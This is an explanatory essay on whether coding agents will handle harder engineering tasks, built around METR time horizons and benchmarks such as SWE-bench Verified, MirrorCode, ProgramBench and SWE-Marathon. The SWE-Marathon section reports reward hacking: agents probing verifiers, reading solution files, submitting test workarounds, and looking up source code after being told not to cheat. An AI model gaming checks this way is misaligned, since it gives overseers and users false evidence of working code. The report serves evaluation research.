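# Whether better reasoning, longer context and automatic validation will let AI agents do substantially harder engineering tasks

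## The claim and the parts of a coding agent

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to do software engineering. A programmer describes a bug or a missing feature in ordinary language, and the agent searches the project's files, changes the code and runs it. *Agentic Much?* (2026) gives the usual short definition: a language model running in a loop with access to tools and a goal. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. Coding agents are already widely used. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of over 456,000 code changes that five agents proposed to public projects within six months.

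Agents now finish some projects that would take an engineer weeks, but fail at others that look similar. A common forecast is that better reasoning, longer context (more text available to the model at once) and better automatic validation (software that checks whether the work is right) will let them do substantially harder tasks. One version comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) projected that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month, if its results hold for real software work. The paper attributed progress up to then mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, together with better logical reasoning and tool use. Longer context is not part of that explanation, which is one reason to examine the three improvements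 separately.

### One bug fix, from report to patch

Sympy is a Python library for algebra. Its kernS function turns text into a mathematical expression. A user reported that the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" made the function crash, because the code used a variable called "kern" before giving it a value. The report consists of a few lines of code and the error message. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces it as an example of a well-specified task. Suppose an agent receives this report and a copy of sympy.

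The run begins when the harness, the ordinary program around the language model, assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools and the bug report. Software then converts the prompt into tokens, numbers that stand for short pieces of text, and the model produces new tokens in response. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes two possible responses, a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The model can only produce text and cannot open a file or run a test itself, so the harness carries out the request, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model's response contains no tool request.

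The loop is simple. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a small agent built for teaching and research, whose central loop takes 18 lines of code. Ark has five tools, which list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, and submit a final patch (a list of lines to remove and add). Codex has more than twenty tools. Most of the engineering effort goes into what surrounds the loop, such as choosing what text to send to the model and repairing malformed replies.

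For the kernS report, the model's first requests would normally be searches, because the codebases in such tasks are usually too large to read in full. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that in *SWE-bench*, the collection this task comes from, the average report ran to 195 words and the average codebase to 438,000 lines. At roughly ten tokens per line, that is over four million tokens of code. The average reference solution changes about 33 lines.

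Next the agent needs to see the bug happen. Anthropic published the log of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working on a different task from the same collection. The model looked over the folders, wrote a short script to trigger the reported error, and ran it to confirm the error. It then edited the source code and ran the script again to check the repair. It submitted its patch after 12 steps, though other tasks in the same evaluation took more than a hundred. For kernS, the agent could copy the script almost word for word from the bug report, and its edit would have to give "kern" a value before the failing line uses it.

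A good harness catches some mistakes as the agent works. In *SWE-agent* (2024), an early research system, the editing tool checks each change for syntax errors. If it finds one, it undoes the edit and returns an error message and the original code.

Between tool calls, the model can also generate tokens to work through the problem before acting. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka describes a reasoning model as a language model trained or prompted to spend more computation on this intermediate work, on checking, or on searching among candidate answers. The reasoning effort setting controls how much computation the model spends this way. A high setting would probably be wasted on kernS, where the error message names the faulty variable. It would probably matter more where the symptom appears far from its cause.

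All of this text has to fit somewhere. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can handle in one call, and it includes the output as well as the input, so long reasoning uses it up too. The model retains nothing from one call to the next. The harness therefore has to send the history again each time, and the total grows quickly. If the first prompt has P tokens and every step adds s more, then n calls process

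nP + s·n(n − 1)/2

input tokens altogether. With a first prompt of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 more per step, the hundredth call has an input of 104,000 tokens, but the hundred calls together have processed about 5.5 million. Providers reduce the cost by reusing earlier computation, which works only if the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. That saves money and time but frees no room in the window. When the history gets too long, something has to go. Ark sends only its last four steps in full, with a short list of the files it has read and the searches it has made, while Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, a technique known as compaction.

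Finally, the agent needs some evidence that the fix works. A verifier is an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a piece of work. For most code, the verifier is a test suite, a set of small programs that call the code and compare the result with the right answer. A verifier only catches errors in the cases it covers. Valente gave Ark a small online-shop program and asked Ark to make it reject orders without a customer or products. The patch passed every test that Ark could run but failed the evaluation, because when the customer record existed but lacked an identification field, the program raised a different type of error from the one the task required. The visible tests could not have revealed this error.

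People use the word "agent" in two ways. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses it only for the model and its prompting, and treats the harness as separate, whereas Anthropic uses it for the model and the harness together. The wider sense is more useful for interpreting test results, since a score always depends on both. OpenAI pointed out in 2024 that GPT-4 solved between 2.7% and 28.3% of the tasks in one benchmark, depending on the harness. In a current example from lecturers at UT Austin, Claude Code is the harness and Claude Fable 5 is the model, and either can change without the other.

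*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) proposes that a program that calls a language model is a harness only if it has four elements: a loop, tools, management of the context, and control over what the model may do, such as a request for confirmation before a destructive command. A program that takes the model through a fixed sequence of stages does not meet this definition, even if it fixes bugs, because the results of one step do not determine which step comes next.

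### SWE-bench Verified

The kernS bug comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from twelve public Python projects. The benchmark is about the simplest kind of test for a coding agent. Each task consists of a real bug report or feature request and the repository (the project's code) as it stood before a human programmer resolved the issue. The agent has to write a patch, and the evaluators then run two groups of tests that the agent could not see.

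OpenAI calls the first group FAIL_TO_PASS. These tests fail on the original code and pass once the problem is solved. For kernS, the test checks that the function turns "(2*x)/(x-1)" into the expression 2*x/(x-1), as the user had asked. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass before the change and must still pass after it, so they catch a patch that fixes one thing and breaks another. The task counts as solved only if both groups pass. Both are held-out tests, unlike the script an agent writes for itself or the tests it finds in the repository.

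"Verified" in SWE-bench Verified means that people screened the tasks. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to examine 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three developers reviewing each task, and removed 68.3% of them for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults. Most of the remaining tasks are small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the developers expected 39% of them to take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes, another 52% to take between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three tasks to take more than four hours.

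Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the research group runs the benchmark today. The prompt contains the bug report, the available tools, a token budget and an instruction not to change the tests. The agent works in a sealed software environment with no internet connection, and Epoch AI deletes the project's history after the bug report because it contains the human solution. The budget allows 2 million tokens of new text and 20 million of repeated text whose computation the provider can reuse. Agents rarely reach this limit unless they get stuck in a loop.

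Held-out tests can also reject good work. In one task, from a tool called pylint, the tests import a function named get_annotation. The human programmer happened to choose that name, and it does not appear in the user's report, so an agent could solve the problem under another name and still fail. OpenAI stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified scores because of faults like this and signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training, as it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed". It is still the easiest introduction to the subject, because many harder benchmarks also consist of a request, a body of code and tests that the agent cannot access.

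### Steps, context and memory

Chen and colleagues separate three things that discussions of long tasks tend to conflate. A long horizon is a property of a task that needs many successive actions, with later ones depending on the results of earlier ones. The context window is a property of the model and the service that runs it. Memory, meaning what remains available from one working session to the next, is a property of the whole system.

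Any of them can vary without the others. A harness can run a thousand-step task through a small window by summarising as it goes, though it may drop something important. A model with an enormous window may start each session with no record of the previous one. A system may store a user's preferences for years without attempting a long task. The three agents in Valente's comparison store information very differently: Codex extracts information in the background for later sessions, OpenCode (a popular open-source agent) saves entire sessions in a database, and Ark discards everything when the task ends. So "longer context" in the forecast could mean a bigger window, better summaries or more durable storage, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

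Chen and colleagues define the number of steps as the number a task requires, but researchers can count only the steps a particular agent took, and a clumsy agent takes more. Partly for this reason, much of the research instead measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, which is the basis of the measure called the time horizon.

### The forecast as five premises

Set out as an argument, the forecast needs all of the following.

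1. Engineering tasks can be ranked by difficulty in a way that agents' success follows. Evidence against this would be large, unexplained differences in success between tasks of the same rank, or an order that changes from one model to the next.
2. Agents fail on hard tasks largely because they reason badly, lose information or cannot tell that their work is wrong. This would be in trouble if most failures turned out to have some other cause, such as missing knowledge of what the customer wanted.
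3. Improving each of these raises success on harder tasks. An experiment that changed only the reasoning effort, the available context or the verifier, and found gains on easy tasks alone, would count against it.
4. Gains on benchmarks hold in real work. Scores that climb while engineers keep rejecting or rewriting the same share of agents' patches would suggest otherwise.
5. The improvements will continue. Here the bad news would be progress that slows, or that costs ever more computing power and human effort for the same gain.

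Some of these claims could be true while others are false. Without a usable ranking of tasks by difficulty, however, "substantially harder" has no clear meaning and the other claims are difficult to test. Remedying a real cause of failure also may not let agents complete harder tasks. If an agent forgets a design decision from early in a project, a longer context window might keep the decision in the prompt, but the model might still fail to use it. Or the remedy might work, and the agent might get further and fail at something else.

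Agents could also improve for reasons other than those the claim gives. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in many ways, so if a model with a longer context window gets better results, the window may not be the cause. The forecast could then come true but still be a poor guide to what a developer should work on next.

Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* raises a different objection. It argues that AI systems have important gaps in vague, high-level skills that people use throughout the working day but never list as tasks. If this is right, the three causes of failure omit these skills, and benchmarks built from separate tasks will tend to miss them too. With the kernS bug, for example, a user has already noticed the fault and reduced it to a few lines that reproduce it by the time an agent receives the report.

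## What makes one engineering task harder than another

A task can be hard because it takes a long time, it has many stages, later stages depend on earlier ones, the request is vague, or it is difficult to tell whether the result is right. These difficulties often occur together, but an agent that copes with one may fail at another.

Two jobs on the program behind an online shop might each take an engineer a day. In one, the engineer gets a list of a hundred badly named functions and renames each of them. In the other, the engineer lets customers save several delivery addresses instead of just one. This requires changing the database schema, which defines what the database stores and in what form, then the storage code that reads and writes the database, then the interface (or API) through which other programs request the data, and finally the client, which is the app or web page that the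 customer uses.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu et al., 2026) uses a very similar pair of examples to separate two quantities. Work exposure is the number of required stages that someone can check separately. Dependency depth is the number of stages on the longest chain in which each stage builds on the one before. The renames have a work exposure of 100 and a depth of 1, while the address change has four stages and a depth of 4. A mistake in one rename doesn't affect the other ninety-nine. But if the new schema has no place to record which address an order went to, the agent will build the storage code, the API and the client on that omission and may not notice until the end.

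Both numbers depend on what someone counts as a stage. An engineer who treated the API and the client as one stage would count three. The numbers are also a poor guide to how many steps an agent will take. Peng and colleagues point out that one command can modify hundreds of files, while finding the source of a single bug can take many steps.

The two requests also differ in clarity. A list of old and new names specifies almost everything about the renaming job. "Let customers save several addresses" leaves open whether one address is the default and what happens to an old order when the customer deletes the address it went to. The renaming job would be vague too if the request were just to choose better names.

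A task is also harder when its mistakes are harder to detect. If the agent misses a use of the old name during a rename, the program will usually crash as soon as a test reaches it. But the address change could pass a separate test for each of its four layers and still lose the addresses on last year's orders.

All this makes it risky to label a task "hard" just by looking at it. Peng and colleagues argue that researchers should measure the difficulty of each stage, since it depends on the agent and on its information, tools, checks and budget. Restructuring the same code may be easy when a failing test shows where the problem is, and difficult when the agent gets no feedback until it puts all the parts together. Peng and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary depth and local difficulty independently. It would include deep tasks with easy stages, such as a migration with explicit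 instructions and a strong check after every stage, and shallow tasks with hard stages, such as unrelated repairs whose failures are ambiguous.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Few benchmarks record stages and dependencies in this way. The best-known alternative is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a skilled human.

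METR first times people on each task. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long (the square root of 2 × 8), not the five hours an ordinary average would give. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

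METR then runs the agent six independent times on each task, with a limit on tokens and time for each run, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An automatic scorer marks each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score without doing the work, and correct the scores when they find it.

The next step is to fit a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the formula. For a task that takes people a time t, it is equivalent to

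probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h and β are two numbers that METR estimates separately for each agent. This is a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. Its horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time, so going from one minute to two counts as the same distance as going from one hour to two. METR picks the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Because the suite contains about 80 families of similar tasks, it also gives each task less weight the larger its family is, so that twenty variations on one problem don't dominate the result.

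Finally, METR reads the horizons off the curve. When t equals h, the formula gives exactly one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting the probability to 80% gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

which depends heavily on β, the steepness of the curve. Suppose h is 12 hours. With a β of 1, the 80% horizon is 3 hours, but with a β of 0.6 it is only about 71 minutes. An agent whose success declines gradually with length can have a very long 50% horizon and still be unreliable on tasks of an hour or two.

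METR would not count the hundred renames as a long task, because it wants tasks that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

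### The estimates

Every row of the table below except the last comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In the last row, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from METR's note on modelling assumptions, and the interval comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a METR researcher (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
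| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The January figures are probably a little high for the newer models, because in March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent 50% horizons by up to a fifth. Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest measured horizon of any public model at that point, but its 80% horizon was far shorter. METR reports that one change to the data "almost doubles" the 80% horizon to over two hours, so it must have been a little over one hour before the change.

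METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its results and refitting the curve each time. The intervals show roughly how much the estimate might have changed if METR had used different tasks of the same sort. The choice of tasks matters, since GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between the previous version of the suite and the January one, mostly because the tasks changed.

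In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing task suite. It has since built a harder suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents METR's results from November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that these results show recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal gives no confidence interval or success rate for that figure, and adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The figure is the most recent available, but for now it is even rougher than the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

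### Why measurements above 16 hours are unreliable

The simplest reason is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. No task was longer than 30 hours. If an agent succeeds at most of the long tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task.

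The suite has so few tasks that a handful can change the result substantially. It includes five public tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed, and it made large gains on three others. When METR left out all the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR thinks that the scores are legitimate and that the model is very good at optimisation problems.

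The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The largest values in a set of noisy measurements tend to be too large, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels indicate. When METR tried to correct for this, the 50% horizons of the best models fell by around 30%, but the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. The intervals in the table do not include this uncertainty.

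A less obvious problem is that a model could improve on easy tasks and get a lower 50% horizon, the headline score. Agents occasionally fail at something trivial, and a steep logistic curve treats such failures as almost impossible. Fitting them makes the curve flatter, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR tested the effect by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's results as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

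This uncertainty is too small to explain the rise from minutes to hours. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are far apart, and METR found that reasonable changes to the analysis generally kept the estimates inside their intervals. But the uncertainty is large enough that the difference between, say, a 14-hour and a 20-hour horizon means little.

### What a 50% horizon does not mean

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less.

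The people METR times are also new to each project, though they have about five years of relevant experience on average and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours. Someone who had maintained the shop's database for years would know at once which programs read the address field, while the contractor would spend part of the day finding out. METR's times are therefore probably longer than an expert would need for the same work in their ordinary job. An agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do what an engineer who knows the project does in a day, and much of that engineer's work does not consist of separate tasks with clear instructions.

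The figure also applies only to the kinds of task in the suite. METR has found similar growth in other fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Even within software, the original suite consists of clearly specified tasks that a program can score, so it leaves out most of the difficulty that comes from vague requests and results that are hard to check. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people graded their work as a whole.

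The November suite partly fills this gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. There are still too few such tasks to estimate a separate time horizon for them.

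An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance on every task of that length. METR reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the older suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help with the mixed third but not with the tasks it always failed.

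The forecast's first premise is that engineering tasks can be ranked by difficulty in a way that agents' success follows. Nguyen and Fithian analysed results from 26 AI models and found that the logarithm of the time humans take on a task predicts its difficulty for AI well overall. They and METR separately found that curves relating success to task length predict results on unseen tasks better when all models share one steepness than when each has its own. So success seems to fall with task length at about the same rate across models, as one would hope with a common scale of difficulty.

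In METR's formula, each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. But Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the results and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs at a fairly steady rate. An advance from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

Human time is a poor guide to the difficulty of individual tasks, as the GPT-5 example shows. This is probably because, as Peng and colleagues explain, two tasks that take a person equally long may differ in their number of stages, their depth, the quality of the available checks, and how hard each stage is for the agent. These differences count against the premise, though I think it holds for averages over many tasks. A manager can't use a time horizon to predict whether an agent will finish a particular three-hour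 job.

### Attempting, succeeding half the time, and delegating

People who say that agents will "take on" harder tasks may mean any of three things. The first is only that agents will attempt them. This is a very weak claim, because an agent will attempt almost any task it is given, including those on which GPT-5 failed every time. Reports of how long an agent ran or how much code it wrote support only this claim.

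People who say that agents will do harder tasks may mean that agents will succeed about half the time, which is what the usual time horizon measures, or often enough for an engineer to hand the task over and do something else. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only a little over one hour at 80%.

The 80% horizon is disputed in both directions. METR found that other reasonable curves could as much as double it. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online critique, argues that the published 80% horizons are an order of magnitude too high, because METR's model describes a task of typical difficulty for its length. Real tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. If that is right, anyone who delegates a mixed batch of one-hour tasks should expect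 more failures than the 80% horizon suggests.

How often an agent must succeed to be useful depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes an engineer eight hours, checking an agent's attempt takes two, and the engineer starts from scratch if the attempt is bad. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the engineer spends 2 + 8(1 − p) hours on average. This is less than eight whenever p is above 25%, and at 50% it saves two hours. If checking takes six hours, as it well might for the address change, the agent has to succeed more than 75% of the time to save the engineer any time. Both calculations assume that the engineer catches every bad attempt. If nobody checks, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time produces faulty work one time in five, which would be intolerable in a payment system but perhaps acceptable in a throwaway script.

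Some uses need success rates of 99% or more, but METR offers no estimate at that level. Such an estimate would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort it.

Data from inside AI companies are more relevant to delegation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's own research, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports some of its estimates. In October 2026, agents completed without human intervention 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Estimated success also differed greatly by kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

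In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses such figures to argue that 80% horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The comparison is loose because the companies' tasks, methods of estimating human time and standards of success all differ from METR's. But METR's suite leaves out vague requests and work that no program can score, so one would expect it to give longer horizons than real work does.

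## What agents can finish at the scale of weeks of human work

No task in METR's January suite would take a person longer than 30 hours, so evidence about projects of several weeks has to come from other benchmarks. These are expensive to run, most contain few tasks, and the times they give for human work are generally estimates. Their results also seem to conflict. In one, an agent spent $251 rebuilding a program, a job that would take an engineer between two weeks and four months. In another, nine models attempted 200 broadly similar jobs and completed none.

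### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

The $251 result comes from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR. Each task starts from a working command-line program, which takes typed commands and prints text. The agent can run the program without limit and read its documentation, but it cannot see the source code or use the internet. It has to write a new program that prints exactly the same output. The 25 target programs range from small Unix utilities to compression tools and interpreters, which run code written in a particular language.

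An agent in this position can check its work unusually well. If the documentation doesn't explain what a command does with an empty file, the agent can run the original program on one and see. It can also run a set of example tests on its code at any time. Epoch AI holds back about a third of the tests so that an agent can't pass by storing the right answers in a table. It counts a task as solved only if the new program passes every test.

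One of the targets is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours. Assuming a 40-hour working week, the agent was between 6 and 49 times as fast as the engineer would be, a range too wide to support more than an order-of-magnitude comparison.

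The best rebuilt versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The one failure was an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. The task remains unsolved under the benchmark's rule, although Epoch AI considers the result near-perfect and most users would probably never notice the fault.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task* gives overall solve rates of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All three models are now several releases old. Epoch AI estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored only about 30%. Every model Epoch AI tested reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none could rebuild any of the large ones. The 19-day run, which cost $2,600 and involved no human help, was presumably one of the failures on large programs. Failed attempts still typically passed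 at least 90% of the tests.

Epoch AI has since dropped the small programs from its leaderboard and now allows each attempt 7 days and 10 billion tokens, so newer scores are not comparable with the 56%.

The main caveat is that the models may have memorised parts of the target programs, which are open source. They have probably seen much of the code in training, and an agent that remembered how gotree works would need to do much less engineering. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs with no such signs and failed on some that had them. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain most of the successes, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped. A model that can't recite a file may still remember how the program is organised.

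### Two hundred programs and no complete copy

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives agents nearly the same job. The agent again gets a working program and its documentation, but no source code or internet access. The 200 target programs include the video converter FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the interpreter for the PHP language. None of the nine models passed all the tests for any program. Claude Opus 4.7, the model that rebuilt gotree, did best, but passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs.

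Program size doesn't explain this. A few of the programs are enormous, but the median has 8,635 lines of code, about half as many as gotree.

A more likely reason is that agents in ProgramBench never see the tests. They have to guess which behaviours matter, try them on the original, and decide when the copy is good enough. The median program has 770 tests, and a single failure means the task is not solved. In MirrorCode, an agent that has overlooked a command will often find out from a failing example test.

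The agents also did far less work. Yang and colleagues allowed them six hours and 1,000 steps per program, but Claude Opus 4.7 averaged only 93 model calls and $3.81 per program, and GPT 5.4 averaged 16 calls and 33 cents. These averages are so far below the limits that most agents must have stopped because they judged the work finished. Spending more did not always produce better results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475 calls and $27 per program but did slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.7.

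The lack of tests is therefore a plausible explanation, but Yang and colleagues didn't rerun the agents with some tests visible to check it.

An online critique, *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, argues that some tasks are unfair. It says the hidden tests for seqtk, a tool for biological sequences, cover two commands that are missing from the documentation given to the agent. Yang and colleagues, however, audited all 200 tasks and found no tests of undocumented commands. The critique also points out that nobody knows how a human engineer would score. At least one task is possible, because within a week of the paper Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task to be solved. It did so at two settings of reasoning effort, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other.

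In one ProgramBench experiment, agents had to write each program in a different language from the original, which should make memorised code less useful. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models, and hardly changed for the rest. The Claude models may have relied partly on memory, or the rule may have pushed them into languages less suited to the job. The other models' results suggest that they did not copy heavily from memory.

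### Large projects with a time limit

Copying a program is an unusual project. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 more varied ones. In one, the agent has to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, in a different programming language. In others, it has to build a C compiler, build a working imitation of the chat service Slack, or speed up a calculation from the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3. Each project would take experts an estimated 40 to 400 hours, or one to ten working weeks. The agents get between 2 and 10 hours and don't know the limit.

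Most tasks come with some tests the agent can run, but stricter hidden tests decide the score. For four tasks that involve imitating commercial products, a second AI agent also uses the finished application to judge its interface, and the task receives the lower of the two scores.

Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of harness and model, with five runs per task and 1,300 runs in total. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs. The newest models in the test were from the generation of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so current agents would probably do better.

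Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the logs of failed runs on ten of the tasks, none of them product imitations, to find out why the runs failed. They excluded crashes of the test system and unclear cases, which left 526 failures.

| Main cause of failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The submitted code did not work | 219 | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 165 | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | 81 | 15.4% |
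| The agent gave up or stopped too soon | 40 | 7.6% |
| Poor checking of its own work | 21 | 4.0% |

Any sign of cheating put a run in the reward-hacking row, whatever else had gone wrong.

GPT-5.5 also recorded whether each run showed weak validation, separately from its main cause of failure, and found it in 524 of the 526 failures. Desai and colleagues conclude that better tests by the agent, or a closer imitation of the official ones, could plausibly have exposed the fault before submission. The figure gives less support than it seems to for the idea that better validation would let agents do harder work. Almost any run that fails hidden tests could count as an example of weak validation, since better tests would by definition have found the fault. The analysis also covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often successful runs had the same weakness. Even when agents find a fault,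 they may not be able to repair it, and many of those that ran out of time may have already found that their programs didn't work.

In 13.8% of the 1,300 runs, the agent tried at least one shortcut, such as probing the verifier or reading a file that contained a solution. In 10.2%, the finished work included a workaround for the tests. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 of these, so none earned credit, but a shortcut that left no trace would not have been counted. GPT-5.5 submitted work containing a workaround in 26% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Yang and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. For three of the models, a panel of AI judges flagged between 20% and 36% of the tasks, mostly because the agent had looked up the original source code.

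The median SWE-Marathon run processed 7.6 million tokens, and the longest processed 877 million. Only about 0.5% of these tokens were new text from the models, and most of the rest were repeated history. Longer runs were not more successful. Among runs on the same task, the fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. Some agents got stuck repeating themselves, including one that made the same tool call 877 times in a row. With Claude Code as the harness, runs with the least repetition of this kind passed 41.9% of the time, and runs with the most passed 3.2%.

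The study's results for Terminus 2, an open-source harness that can compact the history of a long run into a summary, bear directly on long context. All 71 scored runs in which it did this failed, while 8.9% of its other runs succeeded. If the summarised runs had also had an 8.9% chance of success, 71 independent failures in a row would happen about once in 750 times, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the result.

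The link between summaries and failure is still only a correlation. Summaries occur in long runs, and runs are long when the task is hard or the agent is stuck, either of which lowers the chance of success with or without a summary. Differences between the models could also contribute to the correlation. Three of the seven that ran in Terminus 2 had context windows of roughly 200,000 to 260,000 tokens, while the others had a million. If those three are also weaker at programming, they would both fill their windows sooner and fail more often. Testing whether summaries do harm would require running one model on the same tasks and choosing at random which runs to summarise. MirrorCode's harness also uses compaction, and a 14-hour run like the one on gotree probably needed it.

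According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the September 2026 version of the FrontierSWE benchmark has 34 tasks, with a 20-hour limit for each. They include rewriting the version-control program git in the language Zig, decoding speech from recordings of brain activity, and training a weather-forecasting model. Each model attempts every task five times at maximum reasoning effort. Each attempt gets a score from 0 to 100%, and the headline score is the average.

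Partial credit measures progress on projects that no agent can complete. But an average of 50% could mean that an agent finished half the projects and got nowhere with the others, or that it got halfway through all of them. An engineer who wants to delegate a project would much prefer the first agent. FrontierSWE's averages are therefore not comparable with solve rates from MirrorCode or SWE-Marathon.

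### Building on earlier work

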